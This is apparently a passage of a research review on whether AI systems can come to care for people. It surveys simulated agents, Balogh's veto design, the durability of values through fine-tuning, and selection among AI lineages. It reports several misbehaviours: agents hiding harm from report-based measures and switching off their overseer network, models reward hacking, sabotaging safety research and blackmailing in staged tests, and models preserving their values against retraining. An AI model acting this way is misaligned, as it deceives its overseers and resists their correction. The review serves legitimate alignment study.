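An agent's drive is about 3.0 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. If only the partner is hungry, passing the food reduces the partner's drive by about 2.9. It also gives the possessor a 10 per cent risk of going hungry, which raises its own expected drive by about 0.29. Over a single step, passing the food is worthwhile if the coupling weight w is above one tenth. This condition has the form wB > C, with w in the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule, although the agents have no genes and a designer chose the weight.

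As this calculation suggests, the uncoupled possessors seldom passed food, even when they could observe that the partner was hungry. Coupled possessors passed enough food to keep both agents going. Those that could observe the partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that couldn't passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it.

In a more realistic version, the agents couldn't read each other's energy directly. Instead, each displayed an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed function, the same for every agent, computed from its internal state. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then used the same inference on its partner. In a corridor where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the other, coupled pairs with this training survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for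 uncoupled pairs. The method relies on the two agents having the same kind of body, so an AI system could not learn what human distress means by studying its own workings.

### Breaking the link

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a simpler, hand-written controller, then damaged the coupling without changing the rest of the agent. The agent stopped helping when the coupling was off or when it received a false signal of its partner's energy. In the corridor task, the intact agent finished with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, and its partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal made the agents use energy faster, no coupling weight up to 1 led to a rescue in the available time.

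Sanyal acknowledges that the uncoupled agents could hardly have acted differently, because information about the partner could not affect their decisions. The same is largely true of Yoshida and Man's possessors, but less so of the agents in their third environment, an open field where both could gather food. There, an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it. Even an uncoupled agent could therefore benefit from keeping its partner alive, yet none learned to help.

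The stake may have been too small. The probability of an accident was 0.0005 per step, so an agent had only about a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 100 steps. It also valued a reward 100 steps away at only about a third of an immediate one.

This result is a difficulty for the argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) that care could arise without anyone adding it. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep its future options open, and if those options depend on others, it has a reason to protect them. The paper outlines a framework for testing this idea. The agents in the field were vulnerable and could depend on each other, but that wasn't enough to produce care, perhaps because they didn't look far enough ahead. Looking further ahead would not help people much if the AI systems didn't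 need them.

Coupling can also make an agent easy to exploit. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas between agents that gave a weight λ to the other's payoff and 1 − λ to their own. Agents that predicted their partner's moves but gave its payoff no weight did not cooperate. Cooperation lasted when both agents gave the other's payoff enough weight, but when only one did, the other exploited it.

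In the game, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent that looks only one round ahead cooperates with a cooperator if 3 > 5(1 − λ), so λ, the weight it gives its partner's payoff, must be above 0.4. But 5λ is then greater than 1, so the agent also cooperates with a defector and gets nothing every round.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society in *Why Are We Moral?*. They instructed agents based on language models to be selfish, to care for kin, to care for those who cared for them in return, or to care for everyone, and the agents' offspring inherited these instructions. Over 20 runs, selfish agents did badly, and survival was most stable among agents that cared for everyone or for those who reciprocated. These agents could hunt together and share food, so their concern for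 others tended to be returned.

### Balogh's version of Hinton's proposal

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) builds an agent that keeps helping people no matter how much it could gain by neglecting them. Balogh argues that a machine has to be brought up before it can act as a mother, so the agent in this model is the child. A separate "mother" network trains it to look after people and is then removed.

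When a person in this small world gets thirsty and asks for water, the agent has two steps to bring it. The water may be poisoned, and replacing it takes one step. The agent can also ignore the request and earn a reward by doing its own task, which Balogh compares to a child playing a video game. Bringing clean water to the right person earns a token of thanks worth 3.

Balogh first proves that a learner whose objective leaves out the recipient is indifferent to harm. The proof compares two worlds that are identical except that a missed drink hurts people in one and helps them in the other. If this difference doesn't affect the agent's reward, what it observes, or what happens next, the agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so any learning method will lead it to behave the same way in both. Balogh's agents without any measure of harm could observe that people were thirsty, but they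 rarely gave anyone water, and so rarely poisoned anyone. They missed requests at a rate of 0.354 per step.

The theorem doesn't cover richer kinds of training, and Balogh says it doesn't rule out that what a language model has learned about care has an effect. The theorem does imply that some signal has to depend on what happens to the recipient. The token of thanks is one such signal, but an agent that relies on it will stop helping when the reward for its own task is large enough.

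### A fixed vocabulary, a learned measure and a veto

Balogh therefore separates the agent's goals from the actions it is allowed to take. The first part of the design is a fixed vocabulary of harm, which people supply and the agent can't change. It grades an outcome 1 if nobody is harmed, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered and 0 if someone is poisoned. The grade depends on what happens to the person, not on any report about it.

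The second part is a learned measure of acceptability that scores each possible action from 0 to 1. The score depends on the worst harm the agent can still be sure of avoiding if it chooses well afterwards. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent does its own task, it harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so that action scores 0.2. Serving the poisoned water scores 0, and replacing it scores 1.

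The measure learns from the harm vocabulary, not from the agent's own reward. Training a neural network normally changes every connection that contributed to an error or reward, so Balogh blocks changes that come from the agent's reward before they reach the measure. A more enjoyable game can therefore change the agent's preference among permitted actions without changing which actions are permitted.

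The last part is a veto that removes every action with a score below one half. If no action reaches one half, the veto keeps only those with the highest score. The agent then takes the remaining action it values most.

During training, the mother network stops the agent when it proposes something harmful, gives it no reward and does the right thing in its place. Merely correcting the agent didn't work, because if it kept the reward from its own task and also received the thanks for the mother network's help, misbehaving was always the better choice.

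The measure must also work for strangers. An early version of the agent, which had learned people's names, failed with a new person in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh replaced the names with 27 "roles", each a type of action in a type of situation, such as giving poisoned water to someone with two steps left. The scores an agent learned with two people then worked unchanged with 128 people.

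In a test with five runs, Balogh removed the mother network, moved the agent to a larger world and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. Harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, the unavoidable level, because some situations began with poisoned water and only one step left.

### Why a weight can be outbid

A simpler design would give harmful actions a lower value and let the agent weigh them against other actions. Balogh shows that this fails if the agent's own reward can grow without limit. If the penalty for harm is c and thanks are worth 3, the agent prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c, which is 1,003 for a penalty of 1,000.

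Multiplying the value of harmful actions by a number g between 0 and 1 has a similar weakness. However small g is, the agent will commit a harmful act for a large enough one-off prize, because g times the prize can exceed any fixed value. In Balogh's example, the prize must exceed 36 when g is one half, and about 34 million when g is one millionth.

A steady rise in the ordinary task reward is less dangerous, because an agent that stops to help can still earn the higher reward later. Such a rise leads to harm only if g is above about 0.936.

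A veto removes the forbidden action from the comparison, so the agent can't choose it, however high its value. Balogh proves that if the agent's values can be of any size and permitted actions keep their ordinary values, forbidden actions must have a value of minus infinity to be ruled out, which amounts to a veto. If every value lies between −M and M, a penalty above 2M is enough. Many AI systems have bounded rewards, so a large penalty might work in practice, but developers would have to know the bound.

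The weight on people's welfare in Hinton's argument for lasting care is finite, as is the coupling weight in Yoshida and Man's agents, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh either. The veto prevents this, but it depends entirely on the measure it uses, and it enforces any error in that measure just as firmly.

### A test for every update

Protecting 27 separate scores is fairly easy, but in most neural networks the same internal layers serve many purposes, so learning a new task can blur a distinction that care depends on. Balogh's second construction lets these shared layers change only if the change passes a test.

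The agent has a "readout", a final set of connections that turns the network's internal activity into a decision about whether to permit an action. After each proposed learning step, the procedure checks whether some readout with connection weights within a fixed bound could still make every required judgement correctly, with a fixed safety margin. If one exists, the procedure adopts it together with the learning step. If not, it tries half the step, then a quarter and so on, and leaves the network unchanged if none passes.

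The bound is necessary because, as the activity for a kind word and a cruel word becomes more alike, the readout needs larger weights to separate them, and a small disturbance could then reverse the decision. Balogh proves an exact condition for a suitable readout to exist. The network starts with correct judgements and adopts only updates that preserve them, so they stay correct through any number of updates. The proof requires the list of protected judgements to cover every role the agent will meet.

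Balogh tried this in the water world and in a second one where the agent answers people and must avoid saying a harmful word. It can write the word in a private draft, but must replace it before speaking. Balogh then trained the networks further to make their internal activity for the harmful and harmless words more alike. In one of the three networks, the test completely rejected 72 of 120 proposed steps. All three still got much better at their new task. Without the test, the networks made as many as 18 wrong judgements, and their vetoes either forbade every action in some situations or permitted the harmful word.

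Balogh then ran the three protected networks from all 162 possible starting points with a pending request and two, three or four people, for a total of 486 episodes. The agents completed all 270 speech episodes without using the harmful word, and caused no avoidable harm in any of the 486. In 54 water episodes some harm was inevitable, and the agents let the request lapse instead of giving poison. Each episode lasted at most two actions, so the result is a complete check of a tiny simulated world.

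The table compares the learned veto with three alternatives over the 162 starting points, when the agent's own task paid 60.

| How the agent's actions were restricted | Episodes with avoidable harm | Average own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of future harm | 0 | 22.73 |
| Learned veto with the update test | 0 | 22.73 |
| Exact calculation of immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
| No restriction | 144 | 68.67 |

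### When a condition fails

The guarantees depend on several conditions, and Balogh deliberately broke some of them. In one trial, where agents could hide what they had done, an agent whose measure was learned from reports did so on almost every step. Its reported harm was zero, but its real harm was 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level. When the measure used the person's actual state, harm stayed at the unavoidable level, but Balogh says even this would fail if the agent could fake the person's relief.

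In another trial, part of the measure's training came from a source that labelled everything as fine. If that source supplies a share f of the training, the score for missing a request rises from 0.2 to 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 37.5 per cent. A share of 25 per cent changed no decisions. With a share of 40 per cent, the veto began to permit missed requests after 27 updates. Across the larger shares Balogh tried, wrong choices became noticeable only 129 to 535 updates after the guarantee had failed, so someone watching the agent's behaviour would have had no warning until then.

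A measure based only on immediate harm can also fail. In an earlier test, which Balogh preregistered, the measure learned from immediate grades. Four of five runs caused no avoidable harm, but in the fifth the agent kept putting off requests when the water was poisoned. Without the veto, agents in three runs still poisoned people occasionally because old habits persisted, even though their measure was correct. The test failed by the criteria set beforehand, though Balogh considers two of those criteria badly chosen.

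The 27 roles were also no longer enough after small changes to the world. With two people waiting and two steps left, the agent had to start helping at once, but the old roles described only the first person and allowed the agent to do its own task. A limited supply of water caused similar errors. In both cases, the agent needed a longer list of roles and a new check.

Someone therefore has to describe the world completely and correctly before the guarantees apply. Balogh also gave the agents larger rewards to resist, but no greater ability to get around the restrictions. A language model would first have to recognise from ordinary text who needs help and how each action would affect them. Balogh leaves open whether large models form a suitable description internally.

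### Whether the agent would keep its veto

Both of Balogh's preservation theorems assume that nobody, including the agent, can alter the veto or the update procedure. Hinton hopes that an AI able to remove its care would not want to, but Balogh has no general result on whether this agent would choose to keep its care.

One experiment gives some reason for doubt. Balogh let the agent switch off the mother network during training, which freed the agent from interruption. Balogh calculated that the agent does better by switching the network off when the reward for helping, given as thanks, is less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. When the reward was 6 for the task and 3 for thanks, agents in all five runs often switched the network off.

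The agent might treat its own veto in the same way. Hinton's argument assumes that care is one of the AI's goals, but in Balogh's agent care only limits which options it may take. The agent ranks its options by its own reward, which was about three times as high without the veto. The measure of acceptability might not rule out removing the veto either, because it scores an action by whether the agent could still avoid harm afterwards, and an agent without a veto could still bring the water.

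## Language models after further training

Yoshida and Man could set how much a partner mattered to a simulated agent by choosing one number. Nobody can do that with a language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so developers train it to behave considerately instead. They or their customers often train it again later for other purposes, which can change the behavior it learned earlier.

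### Soares's case against expecting kindness

Nate Soares doubts that training would produce human-like kindness. His 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural* responds to the hope that an AI raised among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to care about them. He grants that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably because others trusted kind people and formed alliances with them. But he argues that an agent can also earn trust by building a record of honesty, or by letting others inspect its reasoning, without adopting anyone else's goals.

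Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how far people take on one another's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Evolution shaped these details under particular conditions and in a particular kind of brain. Soares expects them to turn out differently in a very different mind, and the result to be something we wouldn't call kind. We know that power corrupts people, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

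Soares finds it plausible that people understand one another with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain can hurt. Empathy may depend on this shortcut. An AI with a different kind of mind might understand human pain without feeling any urge to relieve it.

Finally, Soares thinks an AI's care for people might not survive its attempts to sort out its own conflicting motives, whereas Hinton expects a caring system to protect its care. Suppose an AI is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. Once it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to everyone or drop it altogether. Soares argues that small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts can greatly change its eventual behavior. He admits that his particular examples are implausible, and he doesn't claim that AI will certainly lack empathy.

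### Copied kindness and slight kindness

One reply is that language models don't have to reinvent human kindness, because they learn from text that people wrote and developers reward them for kind answers. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving children, not for kindness itself. The reply weakens Soares's points about trust and detail, since a model can copy the human details, but it does less to answer his point about reflection. A model could also learn how kind people write without wanting what they want.

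The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defends a more modest claim, that AI could plausibly turn out at least slightly kind. He says the chance may be 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not close to zero. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weaker agents get what they want. He thinks people collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to this, and that even a tiny share might lead an AI to spare humanity. Selection would hardly act against devoting so small a share.

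Christiano also responds to people who list the many accidents of human evolution that made us kind. If each accident added a little kindness, other minds would probably have helpful accidents of their own. The total of ten equal, independent contributions would vary only about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single contribution would. This assumes that the contributions add up. If kindness instead required all ten features, and another mind had an even chance of each, it would have the full set about once in a thousand cases. Nobody knows whether kindness is closer to the first case or the second.

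Soares replied that an AI could satisfy people's preferences in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. For instance, it might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people would escape harm. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. He also concedes that kindness would eventually disappear if a developer kept training an AI on cases where kindness was a serious handicap. Slight kindness is far less than the care Hinton wants, which would outweigh the AI's concern for itself.

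Other critics of Soares point out that people have stayed kind while becoming far more capable. We adopt children and pay to protect tigers. But human abilities grew mainly through culture, with little change to our brains, whereas developers make a model more capable by changing the same weights that produce its dispositions. People are also much less kind to weaker species than to one another, as their treatment of most farm animals shows.

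Seth Herd, who also writes about alignment, accepts that human text and rewards for kindness make a slightly kind AI more likely. He treats whether the kindness would last as a separate problem, which he calls alignment stability. A system with one dominant goal has a reason to keep it, but it is much less clear what a system with many competing goals would end up pursuing. Herd expects people to correct early systems before they become fully autonomous, which might help. Researchers can observe how further training affects a disposition that a model has already learned, though they can't yet observe a superintelligence reflecting on its motives.

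### Harmless answers and concern for people

A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, the longest stage of its training. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data or goals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

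Most studies of durability test whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids misconduct, which is a poor measure of concern for people. A model can refuse to explain how to make a poison because the request resembles others it learned to refuse, without giving any weight to the victim. A better test would be whether the model notices a danger to someone when nobody has pointed it out, and gives up some other aim to help. The closest existing studies score what a model writes about such situations.

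### Drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare the two stages of training to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and in their theory the smaller dataset is the weaker spring:

size of pretraining data × change in fit to it = size of alignment data × change in fit to it

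If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of new training would damage what the model learned from the alignment data 1,000 times as much as what it learned from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues derived this using an assumption about how the data is distributed, which they have not verified.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each one at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). Training error also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it is an imperfect measure of how strongly a model resists change.

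In the second experiment, the team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster when training on the opposite examples began. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretrained behaviour. Scores also fell faster at first for larger models and for models with more pretraining.

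These tests measured the tone of film reviews and the safety of answers, so they provide little direct evidence about concern. The team also trained the models on bad examples, which would make almost any learner worse, so the evidence for a pull toward pretraining comes from the shape of the decline. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples and suggests that the pull is strongest when an example differs sharply from what the aligned model would have written.

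A model may retain traces of a disposition that no longer shows in its answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after other training has weakened a model's safe behaviour, the model relearns it much faster than it first learned it. This helps a developer who notices the loss and retrains the model, but it doesn't help people who rely on the model before then.

### Compassion after ordinary fine-tuning

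Two studies trained compassion for animals into a model and then measured how much of it remained after further training. Developers seldom train models on animal welfare, so the researchers could be fairly sure that any change came from their data. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 invented documents that presented concern for animals as good practice, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. An AI judge then scored each copy's answers to 26 questions about situations that affect animals.

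The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the model trained on answers scored 40.4 per cent. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction-following, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, with no real difference between them. The first model lost its advantage quickly even though the documents contained about 27 times as much text about compassion as the answers.

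Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested compassion toward people, using 15 questions that also covered power-seeking. Models trained on the animal documents scored higher than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned people. They still scored higher after ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.009). Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether trained concern for people lasts. It suggests that concern for one group can spread to another and survive some later training, but it used only one small model and a short questionnaire.

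In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They fine-tuned a similar compassionate model on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or computer programming. The table gives the scores on English questions.

| Later training | Compassion for animals | Moral reasoning under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% |
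| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 71.9% |

Helpfulness training lowered the model's compassion score by about two fifths, while training on programming caused no statistically significant change. With reinforcement learning, the model also scored lower after training for helpfulness (15.4 per cent) than after training on programming (30.3 per cent), on a larger set of questions in several languages.

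Seawell and colleagues think helpfulness training damages a model's compassion more than programming training does because helpfulness training resembles the situations in which the model expresses compassion. The two would then compete for the same internal representations, while programming would use different ones. Helpfulness training may also teach a model to agree with users, who seldom ask about animals.

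The score may have dropped because the model learned to give short, direct answers. The judge gives credit for what an answer mentions, such as whether an animal can feel pain, so such a model would score lower even if it weighed animals' interests as before. The omissions would still matter to someone relying on the model's advice, but they would be a smaller change than a loss of compassion.

The result still poses a difficulty for AI carers, because developers want models to be helpful and companies adapt them to please their customers. If Seawell and colleagues are right, training in how to serve the user is the kind most likely to erode a model's concern for others.

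### Values trained from the beginning

If models drift back toward their pretrained behavior, developers could try to improve that behavior. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and inserted short moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents. Each reflection commented on the text in the first person, in line with a written set of values. Some models were trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, some in both and some not at all. All then received the same fine-tuning.

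Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the written values more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Their advantage on the dilemmas over models trained on the reflections only at the end was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for the largest. Minder and colleagues don't know whether the advantage would keep growing in models as large as commercial ones.

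The team then fine-tuned the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Every model got worse on both tests of values, but those with early reflections kept their lead. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early training gave no clear protection against this rise. When the team mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, the success rate stayed at about 2 per cent and the models recovered most of their lost scores on the values tests.

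The result was similar when the researchers removed refusals directly, by suppressing the internal signal that makes a model refuse. All the models became easy to misuse, but those with early reflections still made better choices in the dilemmas than the others. So a model's refusals can fail while the values it expresses partly survive, which is another reason not to treat refusal as a measure of concern.

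The dilemmas aren't a reliable measure of concern either. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. In the test's scoring, reporting the fraud counts as truthfulness, while hiding it to keep the drug available counts as care and as the risky choice. The models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Those may well be better values for an AI than care that overrides everything else, but a higher score doesn't show that a model cares more about people.

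*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) found that replay, which mixes old examples into new training, had a similar effect in simulated learners much simpler than language models. After learning rules of conduct, the learners entered an environment that pushed them to put their task first. Without replay, some went from breaking the rules less than 1 per cent of the time to breaking them almost always. With full replay, violations stayed at or below 0.01 per cent. But replay also preserved bad early lessons. When the learners met the bad environment first, some with full replay still broke the rules about a tenth of the time after 20,000 rounds of better training.

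Replay also requires someone to choose the examples and include them in each round of training. In that respect it is more like an owner correcting a guardian dog than like a mother's attachment, which needs no outside trainer.

### Misconduct that spreads

The later training in the compassion studies was harmless. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model in one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After they trained models to write insecure computer code, the models began to give harmful advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to code.

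One explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would write such code and then behaves like that character elsewhere. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support. Researchers fine-tuned models to show a trait in one field, and the trait appeared in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over strongly, while malice carried over less.

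A model can also learn bad conduct that nobody intended to teach it. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to score well without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flawed test of its code, a behavior called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in a paper published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They trained models on documents describing such tricks, then put them in environments where the tricks worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite the study's finding that later fine-tuning corrected this conduct in chat-like settings but not elsewhere.

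In a language model, dispositions that people would consider unrelated can depend on the same internal features, so damage to one can also weaken the others. Parental care doesn't seem to erode in this way, since a mother who learns to cheat at cards doesn't usually begin to neglect her children.

The same connection can also help. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and respect for human agency (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). The model did better than one trained only on the usual data on 44 of 53 other tests. When the new conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

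The team then fine-tuned two versions of a model to give bad medical advice, one that had received this training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each version's scores dropped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training in beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
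| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at giving medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one with the beneficial training. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible. Any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change, and the other model had received none.

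Some of their tests come closer to measuring concern for people than refusals do. The trained model gave better answers on mental health and scored 1.000 instead of 0.825 on handling users' emotional reliance. It also refused more often, in 23.9 per cent of alignment tests compared with 13.2 per cent. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the model usually did better even on questions that both models answered. But graders were scoring the quality of the replies, and a model can reply well to a distressed person for several reasons.

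### Training a character

Anthropic tries to shape a model's overall character as well as its conduct in particular situations. It describes the character it wants its models to have in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it also expresses the hope that AI can "embody the best in humanity". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training models to have that character, using staged situations in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

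The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but the model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The model did equally well when trained on a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas and never faced a temptation itself.

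The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. This fallback resembles the drift Ji and colleagues describe and would explain why training a model on different stories can change its behaviour.

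These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which the models' behaviour continued to improve. Behaviour also improved in models trained without the new documents, so the reinforcement learning evidently did not discourage good conduct, and lasting through it was an easier test than Seawell and colleagues' helpfulness training. The staged situations also measure restraint, and a model that declines to blackmail an engineer might still not go out of its way to help one.

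*Open Character Training* (2025) tests whether a trained character lasts within one conversation. An ordinary model gave the first answer, then a model with a trained character responded to "tell me more". A classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 at recognising the intended character from the second answer when the training had included the model's written reflections on its own character, and 0.66 to 0.84 when it had not. A character that lasts through this test could still change if someone retrains the model.

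Durability can also be a problem, because the behaviours that last may not be the ones developers want to keep. Some models have acted to preserve trained values when they expected new training to change those values. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky", meaning that fine-tuning can easily weaken some safety behaviour, while models keep making certain other decisions even when a legitimate operator instructs them not to. Fine-tuning sometimes increased this resistance.

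### From one release to the next

Commercial models go through much more training than the models in most of these experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The improvement included serious cases where the danger emerged from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Astra also applied age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18.

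So a model's conduct in tests can improve from one version to the next. Recognising an unstated danger is also closer to concern for people than refusing an explicit request is. But the comparison measured how safely the model responded, not how much weight it gave to anyone's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings. It adds that readers should consider the results alongside the remaining failures and the findings on whether the model could recognise a test.

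Better scores also don't show that a disposition would last without support. OpenAI trains each version for good conduct, tests it and decides whether to release it. A version that did badly would probably get more training before release. Good conduct across releases is therefore partly due to the developer's continued effort, much as guardian dogs are reliable partly because owners keep choosing reliable ones.

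## Competing lineages of AI systems

Released AI models compete for users, money and computing power, and developers tend to build their next versions on whatever did well. If this process works like natural selection, it could gradually favour systems that help people or systems that neglect them, regardless of what the first developers intended.

### Competition and selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favour selfish AI systems (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, because they differ in goals and abilities, developers make new models by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers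 adopt some models more widely than others. None of this requires a machine to reproduce. For example, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users as Google's Chrome improved, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own design, often at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish motive. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Systems may also spread because they seem useful, even if they aren't, or because their owners find them hard to switch off. A careful developer could build a kinder system, but Hendrycks expects less careful rivals to outcompete it.

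His example depends on how often the agent gets caught. If an undetected offence is worth 1 to the agent and a detected one is worth −10, the agent benefits from breaking the law only when the chance of detection is below about 9 per cent.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers some caring behaviour. A mother's care is selfish in his sense because it spreads her genes, and an AI system's concern for people would be selfish in the same sense if people preferred to copy systems that had it. His conclusion therefore depends on people failing to choose such systems. He thinks they will fail because competition rewards performance over safety. As evidence, he says developers moved from programs like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but nobody fully understands.

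### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they reject Hendrycks's conclusion because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to make wild animals selfish, because those that secure food and defend themselves leave more young. Dog breeders also select, but they kill or stop breeding from dogs that attack people. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which is true of today's AI models, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing.

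*The Selfish Machine*, Boudry's (2025) essay about the paper, names designers, programmers, consumers and regulators as the selectors of AI systems. Developers decide which versions to release, customers decide which to pay for, and regulators can set conditions. If a chatbot encourages suicide, its maker hurries to correct it. But most of these selectors reward a system for serving its customers without causing a scandal, which it can do without caring about people in general. People who are affected by a system but aren't its customers depend mainly on regulators for protection.

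Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, governments regulate it and accidents can ruin a company. Nuclear power has also become safer. However, people notice a plane crash at once but might not notice a model's concern for others weakening over several versions. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that could go wrong. They also acknowledge that engineers don't understand the models' inner workings, but reply that breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without understanding genes, although those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

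A clever AI system might work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this objection close to circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to have a motive to hide it. For selfishness to evolve this way, each version would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it. But selection acts only on what selectors can observe, so a system could pass a poor test without trying to deceive anyone.

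Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the three want people to have absolute and centralised control over AI reproduction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes their distinction but thinks the danger is further off than they suggest. The two camps therefore disagree more about how long people will stay in control than about what blind selection would do.

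### Why dependence on people is not enough

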